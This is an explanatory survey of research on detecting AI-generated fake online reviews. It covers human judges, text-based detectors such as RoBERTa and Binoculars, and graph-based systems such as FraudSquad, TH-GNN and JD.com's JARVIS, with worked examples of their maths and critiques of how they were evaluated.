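Later studies of people mostly agree with the British result. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to recognise AI-generated text, images or voices. Two used restaurant reviews. One is the study by Fröhnel and colleagues, and in the other, 80 people got about half of their 800 judgments right. Only two of 24 results on text of all kinds were clearly better than guessing.

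That count probably leaves out some skilled readers, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of people in each study and ignored how many texts each person judged. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme recognised generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Their result does not count as better than chance because there were only two of them.

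The clearest exceptions involved longer texts or a warning. In one of the few tests outside English, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of short narratives 66% of the time. In a study of 21 women, those who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had no warning. A warning was not enough for the readers in the British experiment, who knew that they were looking for machine-generated reviews. One possible reason is that a review can be as short as two sentences, while a chatbot has to keep up a conversation.

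Regular use of language models may also help. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people who used these models daily for writing recognised generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that gave it away, while short training raised inexperienced readers' accuracy only to about 55%. Meng and colleagues found no benefit from familiarity, but their average participant was at most an occasional user, and a review of 36 or 66 words contains far fewer clues than an article.

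A platform could hire such readers as moderators, and they might do better than its customers. But they could not read millions of reviews a year, so they would need software to choose which ones to read.

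## Detectors that read only the text

Text-based detectors that could flag suspicious reviews for moderators existed before ChatGPT. In *Creating and Detecting Fake Reviews of Online Products* (2022), Salminen, Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used it to generate 20,000 more, 2,000 in each of ten product categories. They then trained a detector to tell these from real reviews. Santos and Antonio report its accuracy as 96.64% in *Improving trust in online reviews* (2025). Human judges in the 2022 study did clearly worse.

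GPT-2 was a weak generator by later standards. Liu and Poesio (2025), in *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains*, gave it the title and keywords of a complaint about a bathroom fitting that kept falling off the wall. It produced a cheerful review of a present for somebody's son, and the researchers switched to another model. The 2022 study showed that a trained detector could beat people at recognising one generator's reviews, but those from better generators might have been harder to recognise.

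### Training a detector

The 2022 detector was a version of RoBERTa, a language model that researchers at Facebook trained to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. Many text-based detectors for reviews still start from RoBERTa or a closely related model. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach follow the usual steps on an unusually large scale in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*.

They collected 90,000 Google reviews of 100 to 300 words, all from before 2018, when customers had no language models to write for them. Software condensed each review into one or two sentences, and one of six language models wrote a new review from the summary with the same kind of rating. Without this matching, a detector could learn, for example, that most of the generated reviews are about restaurants. The six models were versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and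 78,724 of their reviews remained after cleaning.

The next step is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. RoBERTa turns a review into a list of numbers, h, and an added layer converts this into a probability that the review is machine-generated:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b start with no useful values. For each training review, the software computes a loss, which is −log p if a model wrote the review and −log(1 − p) if a person did. A generated review with p = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and one with p = 0.1 gives 2.30. The software adjusts w, b and RoBERTa's own internal weights slightly to reduce the loss. Because RoBERTa already captures a good deal of grammar and meaning, a few thousand examples can be enough for training. Schäfer and colleagues used 70% of their reviews for training, 15% to choose the best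 version, and 15% for the final test.

### Scoring how predictable a review is

Another kind of detector needs no training on labelled reviews. It asks an existing language model how predictable the text is. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where N is the number of words or parts of words. Suppose a model gives the four words of "the lamb was tender" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The perplexity is about 4.5. If the last word is "heroic", with a probability of 0.002, it rises to about 14. Language models tend to pick words that other language models also consider likely, so generated text usually has a lower perplexity than human writing. The two-network defence of 2017 also compared probabilities, but one of its networks had to learn from the attacker's own output.

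Perplexity depends on the subject as well as the writer. A generated review of a theremin contains words to which most models would assign low probability without the request that prompted it. Binoculars, a method from 2024, is designed to correct for this with two language models. It divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions for the same text are according to the other. A low ratio suggests machine writing.

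In *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2025) tested Binoculars on their own collection, DetectAIRev, and on three older ones: the 2022 Amazon reviews, a set of hotel reviews, and the restaurant reviews from *Combat AI With AI* (Gambetti and Han, 2023). Binoculars was right 89% of the time on DetectAIRev but only 50% to 51% of the time on the older sets, and its F-score for generated reviews was about 0.67 on each of those three. A detector that labels everything machine-generated gets the same F-score on an evenly split test, so the cutoff probably did not suit these reviews. A better cutoff might have improved the results, but finding one takes labelled examples, which this kind of detector is supposed to do without.

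### Leaving familiar ground

Schäfer and colleagues trained a detector that reached an F-score of 99.98% on the held-out part of their own data. This and their other overall scores are averages of the F-scores for human-written text and generated text.

They then tested the detector on reviews by three models that it had not trained on: Phi-4, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3. Its F-score hardly changed, at 99.94% for Google reviews of the same length as before and 100% for reviews of health apps, a new kind of product. But the researchers had generated these reviews with the same fifty sets of instructions as the training reviews, which they acknowledge may have helped.

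The results were much worse on RAID, a public benchmark of generated text from several fields. The F-score fell to 40.58% on film reviews, 35.55% on news articles and 30.39% on Reddit posts. Schäfer and colleagues also give a score for each writer in the benchmark, but these scores are easy to misread. If a group contains only generated texts and the detector labels a share r of them correctly, its precision is 1, its recall is r, and its F-score for generated text is 2r / (1 + r). The F-score for human text is 0 because there is none, so the average is

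score = r / (1 + r)

A score just below 50% therefore means that nearly all the labels were right. Schäfer and colleagues interpret a score of 49.98% on one group of their own reviews as half the labels being wrong, which is impossible for a detector that scored 99.98% overall. Converting the RAID scores back into shares gives a more useful picture:

| Writer | Film reviews labelled correctly | Reddit posts labelled correctly |
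|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 100% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 72% |
| Llama, chat version | 99% | 86% |
| Mistral, chat version | 100% | 55% |
| Mistral, plain version | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 5% | 6% |
| People | 88% | 96% |

The chat versions have been further trained to follow requests, while the plain versions and GPT-2 only continue a text. The detector was trained only on text from models that follow requests. It recognised nearly all the film reviews by the four models of this kind in the table and missed almost all of those by the others.

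Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the subject of a text matters more than the model that wrote it, partly because their detector missed Mistral's texts in RAID even though it was trained on Mistral. But they trained it on the version that follows requests, and it caught almost all of that version's film reviews in RAID, so the type of model clearly matters a great deal. Subject matters too, since the detector missed over a quarter of ChatGPT's Reddit posts and flagged 12% of the film reviews by people as machine-generated.

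The detector is more useful to a review platform than its F-score of 40.58% suggests, because someone who generates reviews with a popular chatbot is using the type of model it recognises. It would offer little protection against someone who trains a plain model on reviews, as Adelani and colleagues did with GPT-2.

Other evidence also suggests that subject matters. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions and tested them on answers from five smaller models. On questions from the same collection, RoBERTa's AUC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. On questions from another collection, the AUC of a similar detector, DeBERTa, fell to between 0.50 and 0.61, which is close to guessing, although that of a third, ELECTRA, stayed above 0.90. Training on more subjects also helps. When Schäfer and colleagues trained one detector on their own reviews and all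 three RAID fields, it scored above 95% on each.

All these tests use text from older models than a fraudster could use in late 2026. The newest of these models date from 2025, and some researchers use much older ones. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) presents a new detector but tests it on user reviews written by GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, PaLM and Llama 2.

### Learning a new model from a few examples

*A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) points out that new models appear so often that collecting thousands of training reviews from each is impractical. Agrahari and colleagues designed their detector to learn to recognize each new model's reviews from a handful of examples. They built a dataset for it, DetectAIRev, with about 56,000 human-written reviews and 179,000 generated ones, covering books, clothes, films, hotels, restaurants and other things.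 The generated reviews came from seven models, including versions of GPT-3, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek.

Their method treats humans as one author and each language model as another. A fine-tuned RoBERTa turns every review x into a list of numbers, e(x). For each author c, the detector averages the lists from p example reviews to get a prototype, a kind of typical review by that author:

a_c = (1/p) × Σ e(xᵢ)

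It then measures the squared distance d_c from a new review to each prototype and converts the distances into probabilities:

P(author c) = exp(−d_c) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ)

Suppose a review is at a squared distance of 1 from the human prototype, 3 from model A's and 4 from model B's. The probabilities that a human, model A or model B wrote it are then about 84%, 11% and 4%. During training, the software repeatedly draws small random sets of examples and test reviews, and adjusts RoBERTa so that reviews end up closer to their author's prototype. The detector worked best with eight examples per author. With 64, its accuracy fell from 98% to 92%, perhaps because the larger sets were more alike from one round to the next.

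A platform can add a new model by averaging a few of that model's reviews into a new prototype. It has to know that the model wrote them, which is easy if the platform can generate the reviews itself but hard if the model is private.

The detector reached an accuracy of 98.3% on DetectAIRev. Without training on other collections, it was right 88% of the time on hotel reviews by GPT-4 and 70% on the 2022 Amazon reviews. Agrahari and colleagues attribute the weaker Amazon result to the wording of product reviews. GPT-2 wrote the generated half of that set, though, which may also have lowered the score. The scores imply that the detector also flagged about a third of the real Amazon reviews as machine-generated, errors that can't be due to the use of GPT-2.

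### Hotel reviews in ten languages

Most of this research uses only English. *MAiDE-up*, the source of the hotel reviews in that test, contains 10,000 real reviews from Booking.com and 10,000 written by GPT-4, divided equally among Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Korean, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Each language has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The researchers gave GPT-4 the name and city of a hotel and some real reviews as examples.

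A multilingual version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 16,000 of the reviews, classified the rest with 94.8% accuracy. With 200 training reviews (ten real and ten generated per language), it reached 76.6%. Most of the improvement came with the first 2,000 training reviews. Ten native speakers judged 20 reviews each and were right 71.5% of the time. Their accuracy ranged from 65% in English and Turkish to 80% in Romanian, but with 20 reviews per language, these differences could easily be due to chance.

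With little training data, the detector was least accurate on English and Korean and most accurate on German and Romanian. It also did slightly worse on positive reviews (79.9%) than on negative ones (82.6%), which is unfortunate because most paid reviews are positive. The accuracy figures apply only to GPT-4, the only generator tested, and to the instructions the researchers wrote.

### Why trained detectors beat readers

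Some of these scores seem hard to reconcile with the British experiment. Meng and colleagues reported that people could not recognise generated reviews, and that language models not trained for the task mostly labelled them real when judging the same 50 reviews. The experiment did not test a trained detector. But a trained detector still does better than people when both judge the same kind of review. Santos and Antonio asked ten people to judge 20 hotel reviews, where guessing would get 50% right. The people averaged 60.5%, and a trained detector got 95%.

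The main advantage a detector has over a human reader is its labelled examples. A reader in an experiment might see 50 reviews and never learn which were generated, while the detector is trained on thousands of labelled ones. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that includes film reviews by nine language models, reports average AUCs of 0.65 and 0.997 for RoBERTa, apparently from before and after training on the benchmark. Like the two-network defence, a detector can also add up many small differences.

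Even a simple detector can work well. Santos and Antonio paired 800 real reviews of Chicago hotels with 800 from ChatGPT, Gemini and two commercial writing tools. A classifier that used only word frequencies was right 93% of the time. Words such as "despite" and "overall" were common in the generated reviews, while real guests mentioned more places, dates and times.

Some of the differences come from how researchers build their test sets. In the Google data, generated reviews had on average 21 more punctuation marks and 42 more distinct words than human ones. The best single cutoff on the number of punctuation marks would sort an even mix with about 83% accuracy. Extra length may account for some of this. In *MAiDE-up*, real and generated reviews had similar average lengths, at 41 and 47 words, but the real ones varied twice as much in length, so a very short or very long review was probably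 real.

The words most typical of real reviews in *MAiDE-up* include "habitacion" and "ubicacion", the Spanish words for room and location without their accents. Hurried guests leave out accents, and GPT-4 normally puts them in. This difference would disappear if customers' phones corrected their spelling or if someone told the model to write carelessly.

A score near 100% therefore mostly shows that the detector has learned to separate two particular sets of text. That is still impressive, since people can't do it. A platform that knew which model and instructions a campaign used could probably find most of its reviews, but the campaign's organiser has no reason to use the same instructions as the researchers.

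### Short and altered reviews

Short reviews give a detector less evidence. If each word contributes a small independent clue, the gap between the average scores of human and generated reviews, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of words. Suppose the averages are three standard deviations apart for 200-word reviews. With a cutoff halfway between them, the detector misclassifies about 7% of reviews. At 50 words the gap is 1.5 standard deviations, and the error rate is about 23%.

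Schäfer and colleagues saw the same pattern, but with far fewer errors. The F-score for the three new models was 99.37% on reviews of 20 to 100 words and 99.94% on longer ones, so errors were roughly ten times as common on the short reviews. The detector still found about 97% of the short reviews by Qwen3, the model whose reviews it detected least often.

Short honest reviews can also look generated because they use stock phrases. Agrahari and colleagues report, for example, that their detector attributed a customer's "Great value. Worked as expected. Would buy again." to a language model. It made the opposite mistake with a generated review that called a product okay but nothing special.

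Longer text does not guarantee accurate detection either. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) tested 18 open-source detectors on academic peer reviews, which are usually much longer than customer reviews, and found that most did poorly.

Paraphrasing can defeat a detector that has not trained on paraphrased text. Schäfer and colleagues asked the language model to revise some of its reviews to sound more human, and paraphrased others with software that altered the wording and spelling. Their own detector, which had trained on both kinds, caught them all. A detector trained on RAID's film reviews caught 95% of the unaltered reviews, 81% of the revised ones and 53% of the paraphrased ones, according to the same conversion of scores. It also flagged 56% of the human-written reviews, a slightly higher share than of the paraphrased ones.

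Editing by hand has been less of a problem so far, though the evidence is thin. When Agrahari and colleagues manually rewrote reviews, changing the style but keeping the meaning, their detector's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 89.5%. That is a good result, but the researchers were not professional fraudsters and could not keep revising each review until it passed. Editing every review also brings back some of the labour cost that a language model is supposed to remove.

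### What a flag is worth on a live site

Most of these tests use about as many generated reviews as human-written ones, so precision would probably be lower on a live site. If b is the share of reviews that are machine-generated, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate, meaning the share of human-written reviews that the detector flags, then

precision = r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

Suppose a detector has 95% recall and a 2% false alarm rate, and a site receives 100,000 reviews:

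| | 5% machine-generated | 1% machine-generated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine-generated reviews | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 4,750 | 950 |
| Human-written reviews flagged | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 71% | 32% |

When only 1% of reviews are machine-generated, about two thirds of the reviews the detector flags are human-written. To reach 95% precision at that share with the same recall, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

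A detector can achieve such a rate on familiar text. One that Schäfer and colleagues trained flagged about 0.04% of human-written short Google reviews, but 12% of human-written film reviews. At the higher rate, precision would be at most 8% if 1% of reviews were machine-generated. Another of their detectors, trained on news articles, labelled all of their Google reviews as generated, including the human-written ones. A platform would therefore have to measure false alarms on its own recent reviews before relying on a detector, and few of those reviews come with proof that a person wrote them.

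A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more generated reviews. The right cutoff depends on what happens to flagged reviews. If a detector flags 2,930 reviews, 950 of them machine-generated, sending them all to moderators may be worthwhile, but deleting them all would anger the nearly 2,000 customers who wrote the rest.

### Honest customers who use AI

These calculations count every machine-generated review as a success, including the one that a language model wrote for Ana from notes on her real dinner. If half of the machine-generated reviews on the site are honest, only 36% of the flagged reviews in the first column are fake, and 16% in the second. (This leaves out any fakes among the human-written reviews that the detector flags by mistake.)

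Santos and Antonio warn that their own detector could flag reviews whose writers used AI only to fix their grammar or style, and that strict rules could discourage people who need that help. Customers writing in a second language would be hurt most. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Using AI to catch AI* (2025) describes a detector that found over 97% of generated reviews, and calls flawless spelling and grammar a major red flag. But honest customers also use writing assistants to correct their spelling and grammar. Agrahari and colleagues found that their detector sometimes misclassified polished human reviews as generated.

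The published false alarm rates do not measure this problem. Schäfer and colleagues chose human reviews from before 2018 to be sure that none were written with a language model. This makes their labels reliable but excludes reviews that customers now write with AI, so a low false alarm rate on this sample is not evidence that the detector would avoid flagging Ana's review.

One reply is that a machine-generated review is inherently deceptive, whoever posts it, because a language model has no experience of the world. *MAiDE-up* cites researchers who make this argument about hotel reviews. The argument is convincing when the model invents the stay, but much weaker when a guest supplies the facts and checks the result, because the review then describes the guest's own experience, and regulators ask whether the reviewer had the experience.

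Santos and Antonio suggest that sites set clear rules on which uses of AI they allow and give customers a way to disclose that they had help. Honest customers would then at least know what is acceptable. Disclosure is less useful against fraud, because a fraudster can also tick a box for help with grammar. If a site treats disclosed reviews worse, honest customers also have a reason not to disclose.

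They also suggest training detectors to distinguish AI-assisted reviews from wholly generated ones. This might protect someone who uses AI only to correct a few sentences. It would not help Ana, who had AI write her review from a few notes, because a person who never visited the Copper Pot could invent similar notes and get much the same paragraph. Better training can't solve that, because the text doesn't show whether the dinner took place. To find out, a platform has to look at other evidence, such as a booking or the account's history.

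## Detectors that combine text with account activity, tested on simulated campaigns

When a review's text can't show whether the visit it describes took place, a detector can also use the platform's data on the account, the timing and other reviews of the same business. To test such a detector on machine-generated reviews, researchers have to supply the accounts and dates themselves. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with Amazon data in *Detecting LLM-Generated Spam Reviews* and built a detector, FraudSquad, that found 99% of the fakes in one test.

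### An invented campaign among real reviews

Liu and colleagues started with 86,758 Amazon reviews from 2022, covering 7,617 products. They picked 500 products with low ratings and few reviews, since sellers of such products have the most to gain from fake praise. Three freely available language models, Qwen2, Llama 3 and Qwen-DSR1 (a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1), each wrote five positive reviews of every product, based on its Amazon description and one genuine review. The roughly 2,500 reviews from each model formed a separate data set.

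The generated reviews averaged 55 to 61 words. Those for the same product had little wording in common, so they lacked the copied text that exposed many human writers.

The researchers simulated taking over existing accounts to post the reviews, favouring accounts that had written many reviews. Each account posted two fake five-star reviews at random times within five days of the product's first real review. Each data set has about 1,250 controlled accounts, all with ordinary histories, and 2.8% of its reviews are fake.

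Liu and colleagues define spam as coordinated posting from controlled accounts, which is close to the idea of a campaign, so a machine-generated review is not automatically spam. In their data, however, every review that they generated belongs to the campaign, and customers wrote nearly all the others before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. A detector that recognised only machine writing could get a perfect score, because the data contain no honest machine-generated reviews like Ana's.

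### How FraudSquad classifies a review

FraudSquad treats each review as a point in a graph. It links two reviews if they come from the same account, give the same product the same star rating, or were posted for the same product in the same month. Each Amazon graph has about 4.1 million links. FRAUDAR needed accounts that posted several reviews, but two of FraudSquad's three kinds of link work even when every account posts only once.

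BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, turns the text of review i into a list of numbers, Xᵢ. A second list, Zᵢ, represents the review's label, which can be fake, genuine or unknown. FraudSquad combines them:

Hᵢ = Xᵢ + PReLU(Xᵢβ₁ + Zᵢβ₂)β₃

The βs are weights that the software learns, and PReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and rescales negative ones. During training, the software hides the labels of the reviews it is currently learning to classify so that it cannot read the answers from Zᵢ.

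The next step, called attention, decides how much each linked review should count. The software multiplies Hᵢ by three more sets of weights to get a query Qᵢ, a key Kᵢ and a value Vᵢ. The share of attention that review i gives to a linked review j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(Qᵢ · Kⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Qᵢ · Kₖ)

where the sum runs over all the reviews linked to i. These shares then produce a weighted average of the linked reviews' values:

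H̃ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼVⱼ

If the products of a review's query with the keys of its three neighbours are 2, 2 and 0, the neighbours' shares are 47%, 47% and 6%. FraudSquad does this three times in parallel with different weights and joins the results.

A gate then sets the balance between the review itself and its neighbours:

gᵢ = sigmoid([Oᵢ, H̃ᵢ, Oᵢ − H̃ᵢ]β₄)

Ĥᵢ = gᵢOᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)H̃ᵢ

Here Oᵢ is a reweighted version of the review's own list, and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a gate of 0.9, the result is 90% the review's own information and 10% its neighbours'. FraudSquad repeats the attention and gate steps once, which lets information from neighbours of neighbours reach the review. A small network then converts the result into the probability that the review is fake.

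Suppose a desk lamp has three genuine reviews and receives five fake five-star reviews in its first week. The wording of each fake may be only slightly suspicious, but its rating and date link it to four others with similarly suspicious wording, and the five together are much better evidence of fraud than one.

### Results on the generated reviews

The researchers trained FraudSquad on 1% of the reviews in each data set, or about 890 reviews, including roughly 25 fakes. They used another 9% for validation, which usually means choosing the best version of a detector, and the remaining 90% for testing. FraudSquad flagged the 3% of test reviews that it scored highest.

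The comparison included five graph-based detectors that used hand-made features, such as facts about ratings and reviewers, in place of the text itself. It also included a network that read only the text and another that used only the hand-made features. Each cell gives precision and then recall:

| Detector | Evidence | Qwen2 | Llama 3 | Qwen-DSR1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FraudSquad | Text and links | 92% / 99% | 91% / 98% | 89% / 96% |
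| Text network | Text | 48% / 56% | 69% / 57% | 76% / 58% |
| GTAN | Features and links | 45% / 48% | 63% / 68% | 65% / 69% |
| CARE-GNN | Features and links | 44% / 48% | 46% / 49% | 48% / 51% |
| GAT | Features and links | 43% / 47% | 21% / 23% | 23% / 25% |
| DGA-GNN | Features and links | 36% / 43% | 78% / 81% | 22% / 17% |
| PC-GNN | Features and links | 32% / 34% | 43% / 46% | 51% / 55% |
| Feature network | Features | 35% / 38% | 9% / 9% | 46% / 49% |

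On the Qwen2 reviews, FraudSquad's exact figures were 92.36% precision and 99.02% recall. The precision could hardly have been higher. If a detector has to flag 3% of the reviews and only 2.8% are fake, even a perfect ranking gives a precision of 2.8 / 3, or about 93%. In general,

precision = recall × (share of reviews that are fake / share flagged)

The Qwen2 test had about 80,300 reviews, around 2,250 of them fake, and FraudSquad flagged about 2,410. At least 160 of those had to be genuine. About 185 were, so only some 25 of the false alarms were avoidable. (The figures for the text network and DGA-GNN do not fit the formula, so those two detectors probably flagged a different share.)

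A real platform does not know what share of its reviews is fake. If it flagged 3% when only 1% were fake, precision could not exceed one third, even with a perfect ranking.

FraudSquad's lead is large, but the table is less useful for comparing the older detectors. DGA-GNN's precision was 36% on one data set, 78% on another and 22% on the third, even though the same posting rules applied to all three. Four of the five older graph-based detectors did better on Qwen-DSR1 than on Llama 3, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the two Qwen models write reviews that are harder to detect than Llama 3's. The detectors had only about 25 labelled fakes to learn from, so much of the variation may be due to chance.

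To see what the links contributed, the researchers removed the graph and classified the reviews by their BERT lists alone. The results got worse on every data set, most of all on two further collections, described below, in which people had written the fakes. Text alone was thus fairly good evidence for identifying the generated reviews, as it usually is when a detector has trained on the same model's output. Adding the hand-made features back to the full system made little difference on two of the generated sets and lowered precision by six percentage points on the third.

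Liu and colleagues also point out that BERT is much smaller than the models that wrote the fakes, so detection takes less computation than generation. They argue that this reduces the incentive for fraud. The reduction is probably small, because the text is already the cheapest part of a campaign.

### The scripted behaviour

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the accounts would behave. They chose the five-day window, the five-star ratings and the two reviews per account, and based none of these choices on observations of a real campaign run with a language model. FraudSquad then looked for reviews that shared an account, a rating or a month, which is what the posting rules had produced.

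How closely the two match is easy to see from the five fakes for one product. Five reviews make ten possible pairs. The table compares the simulated campaign with a slower one that posts a single fake each month, every time from a different account:

| Link between two fakes | As simulated | One a month, separate accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same account | Up to 2 pairs | 0 |
| Same product and rating | 10 pairs | 10 pairs |
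| Same product and month | Usually 10 pairs | 0 |

The links by rating would remain in the slow campaign, but they also connect each fake to every genuine five-star review of the product, and there would be more of those reviews after five months. FraudSquad might still find most of the fakes from their wording. Liu and colleagues did not vary the timing or the number of accounts, so we can't tell from their results how much recall would fall.

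The script makes detection harder by using active accounts with honest histories, which do not look new or briefly used and so lack two of the usual warning signs. But it also makes detection easier, because a product that real customers rate poorly and seldom review suddenly has several five-star reviews in its first days. A simple rule that flagged this pattern might have caught many of the fakes. Comparing FraudSquad with such a rule, which the study does not do, would have shown how much of its success required a language model and a graph.

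The labelled fakes used to train FraudSquad and the fakes it was tested on also came from the same campaign, with the same model, instructions and posting rules. This resembles the realistic case of a platform that has confirmed 25 fakes from a campaign and wants to find the rest. The experiment did not test whether FraudSquad can find a campaign that nobody has noticed yet.

### Behaviour that nobody scripted

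Liu and colleagues also tried FraudSquad on real posting histories. One collection had 5,854 reviews of Chicago hotels, labeled by Yelp's filter. FraudSquad did much worse there, with a precision of 33.67%, a recall of 38.00% and an AUC of 0.70. It still beat the other detectors, none of which exceeded 23% precision. Flagging reviews at random would have given 13% precision, and the highest possible precision at the chosen cutoff was 89%.

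Yelp's filter also hides honest reviews, so this does not necessarily mean that FraudSquad misses real fraud. FraudSquad was also trained on only one percent of the collection, or about 59 reviews, of which Yelp had filtered about eight.

More labels make a large difference. Zuo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Let Relations Speak*, tested four of the same older detectors on 45,954 Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants, and used 40% of them for training. The AUCs from the two studies were:

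| Detector | Trained on 1% | Trained on 40% |
|---|---:|---:|
| GAT | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| PC-GNN | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| GTAN | 0.60 | 0.92 |

The three detectors designed for fraud improved a great deal, while GAT, a general-purpose graph network, did not. The restaurant reviews may account for part of the change. Zuo and colleagues did not test FraudSquad, but it might also have done much better with several thousand labelled examples.

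Their own system joins a graph network to a language model with seven billion parameters. The graph network summarises each of the three kinds of link as a list of numbers. These lists are inserted into a prompt, and the language model outputs "fraud" or "normal". The prompt contains no review text, because this version of the Yelp data has only numerical features. The system's AUC of 0.921 was barely above the 0.919 of the best earlier graph-based detector, but it found 83% of the filtered reviews, against 77% for that detector. Replacing the language model with a simple classifier lowered the AUC to 0.773.

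When Zuo and colleagues gave the system only one kind of link at a time, links between reviews from the same account worked best, with an AUC of about 0.89. This could be because some accounts post fake reviews repeatedly, but Yelp's tendency to classify a reviewer's reviews together would also make these links informative.

FraudSquad's best result on unscripted behaviour came from a Chinese question-and-answer site where people were paid to promote brands in 2015. About 34% of the 133,317 entries were part of these campaigns. FraudSquad trained on 0.1% of the data and flagged 30% of the entries in the test. Its precision was 99.91%, and its recall was 87.67%, about as high as possible when flagging only 30% of the entries.

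That is evidence that text and links together can expose an organised campaign, but this case was easier than Yelp. Even with only hand-made features, the network reached 64% precision, and Liu and colleagues say the campaigns on this site had clearer patterns. The posts also came from human workers, years before software could do the whole job.

### Fake profiles run by agents

An organiser can also let an AI agent run the whole account. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent4SR, a research system in which each agent takes on an invented personality, chooses products, rates them and writes reviews to match. The agents target recommender systems, which suggest products based on users' ratings. With enough fake profiles, an organiser can push a product into other people's suggestions. Researchers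 call this a shilling attack.

Swarup and colleagues built a detector called TH-GNN to find such profiles. It classifies users and uses separate kinds of points for users, reviews and products. Every link carries a time, and the attention step adjusts for how far apart two events were. The detector also looks at the gaps between a user's successive reviews, at times t₁, t₂ and so on:

b = [log(1 + t₂ − t₁), log(1 + t₃ − t₂), …]

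The logarithm turns a gap of one minute into 4.1 and a gap of ten days into 13.7, with times in seconds. This keeps one long break from hiding a series of very short gaps. A small recurrent network processes these numbers in order, and TH-GNN combines its output with the graph and with RoBERTa's encoding of the review and product text.

Swarup and colleagues report that TH-GNN had an average F-score of 0.825 on agent-run profiles, compared with 0.716 for the next-best detector, a text-based one they call SemanticShield. In a test with all five kinds of attack, removing the information about time lowered TH-GNN's F-score from 0.872 to 0.821, while removing all the text lowered it only to 0.839.

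They also say that SemanticShield does no better than chance when a site has ratings but no review text, but their results table contradicts this. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings without review text, SemanticShield's F-scores were between 0.71 and 0.80, about the same as on the three collections that do have text. A detector that reads only reviews can't tell users apart if none of them has written any text, so either this version of SemanticShield used some other information or the figures are wrong.

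The original *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) detects fake profiles from the items users chose, without using review text. It first picks out users whose history closely resembles someone else's or contains many unpopular items. A language model then reads the titles and descriptions of everything each suspect chose and judges whether one real person would plausibly have chosen them all. On MovieLens, it found all the fake profiles in six kinds of attack and wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of genuine users.

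A defence can therefore work without review text by using text about the products instead. However, none of the six attacks used agents with invented personalities, and an agent that picks films to suit a character might produce a more believable list.

TH-GNN's figures have more serious problems. With one fake profile per 100 genuine users, it reportedly found 89.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4.1% of genuine users. Among 1,000 genuine users and ten fakes, that would mean nine correct flags and 41 false ones, giving a precision of 18% and an F-score of about 0.30. The reported F-score is 0.872, which at those error rates would require about one user in five to be fake.

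The false alarm rates for all four detectors and all five attacks are also identical, to three decimal places, across collections of films, books, clothes and local businesses. Independent measurements would hardly ever agree so exactly, so the results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

TH-GNN has the same problem with scripted behaviour as FraudSquad, and the description of the script is less complete. Swarup and colleagues call timing the most informative signal but do not say how they chose the dates of the fake reviews. They also give each fake profile a budget of 10% of the catalogue. For the book collection that would be 15,200 books, while the average genuine user had reviewed about nine. Elsewhere they describe agents that write 10 to 20 reviews. If the 10% budget is correct, counting reviews would be enough to expose the fake accounts.

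### Retrieving evidence at JD.com

Researchers who work for a platform can use real accounts and dates instead of made-up ones. In *JARVIS*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that uses the internal records of JD.com, the Chinese retailer where most of them work. These records include devices and network addresses, which are missing from public review data. JARVIS gathers evidence about a suspicious review and gives it to a language model, which judges the review without special training for the task.

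It begins by searching for similar reviews. The similarity between the suspicious review r₀ and another review rᵢ is

s(r₀, rᵢ) = λ × cosine(e₀, eᵢ) + (1 − λ) × word match(t₀, tᵢ)

where e is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a review's text and photos, and t is the text plus a written description of the photos. The cosine can find a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, while the word match can find an unusual phrase that several reviews repeat. Lu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so the two count equally. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 and a word match of 0.2 would score 0.5.

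JARVIS takes the 25 most similar reviews and looks up the accounts, devices, network addresses and products connected with them. It then adds other reviews from the same sources, within a time limit. For example, similar wording in reviews of a desk lamp, a kettle and a dog lead might be a coincidence, but that is much less likely if all three accounts logged in from one phone.

A language model (Qwen3) receives these connections and returns a verdict, a risk score and an explanation of the evidence. JD.com acts on high-risk reviews automatically, and staff use the explanation to check medium-risk ones.

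Lu and colleagues first compared JARVIS with other detectors on 300,000 stored JD.com reviews:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| JARVIS | 98.8% | 90.1% |
| JD.com's existing system | 95.3% | 83.0% |
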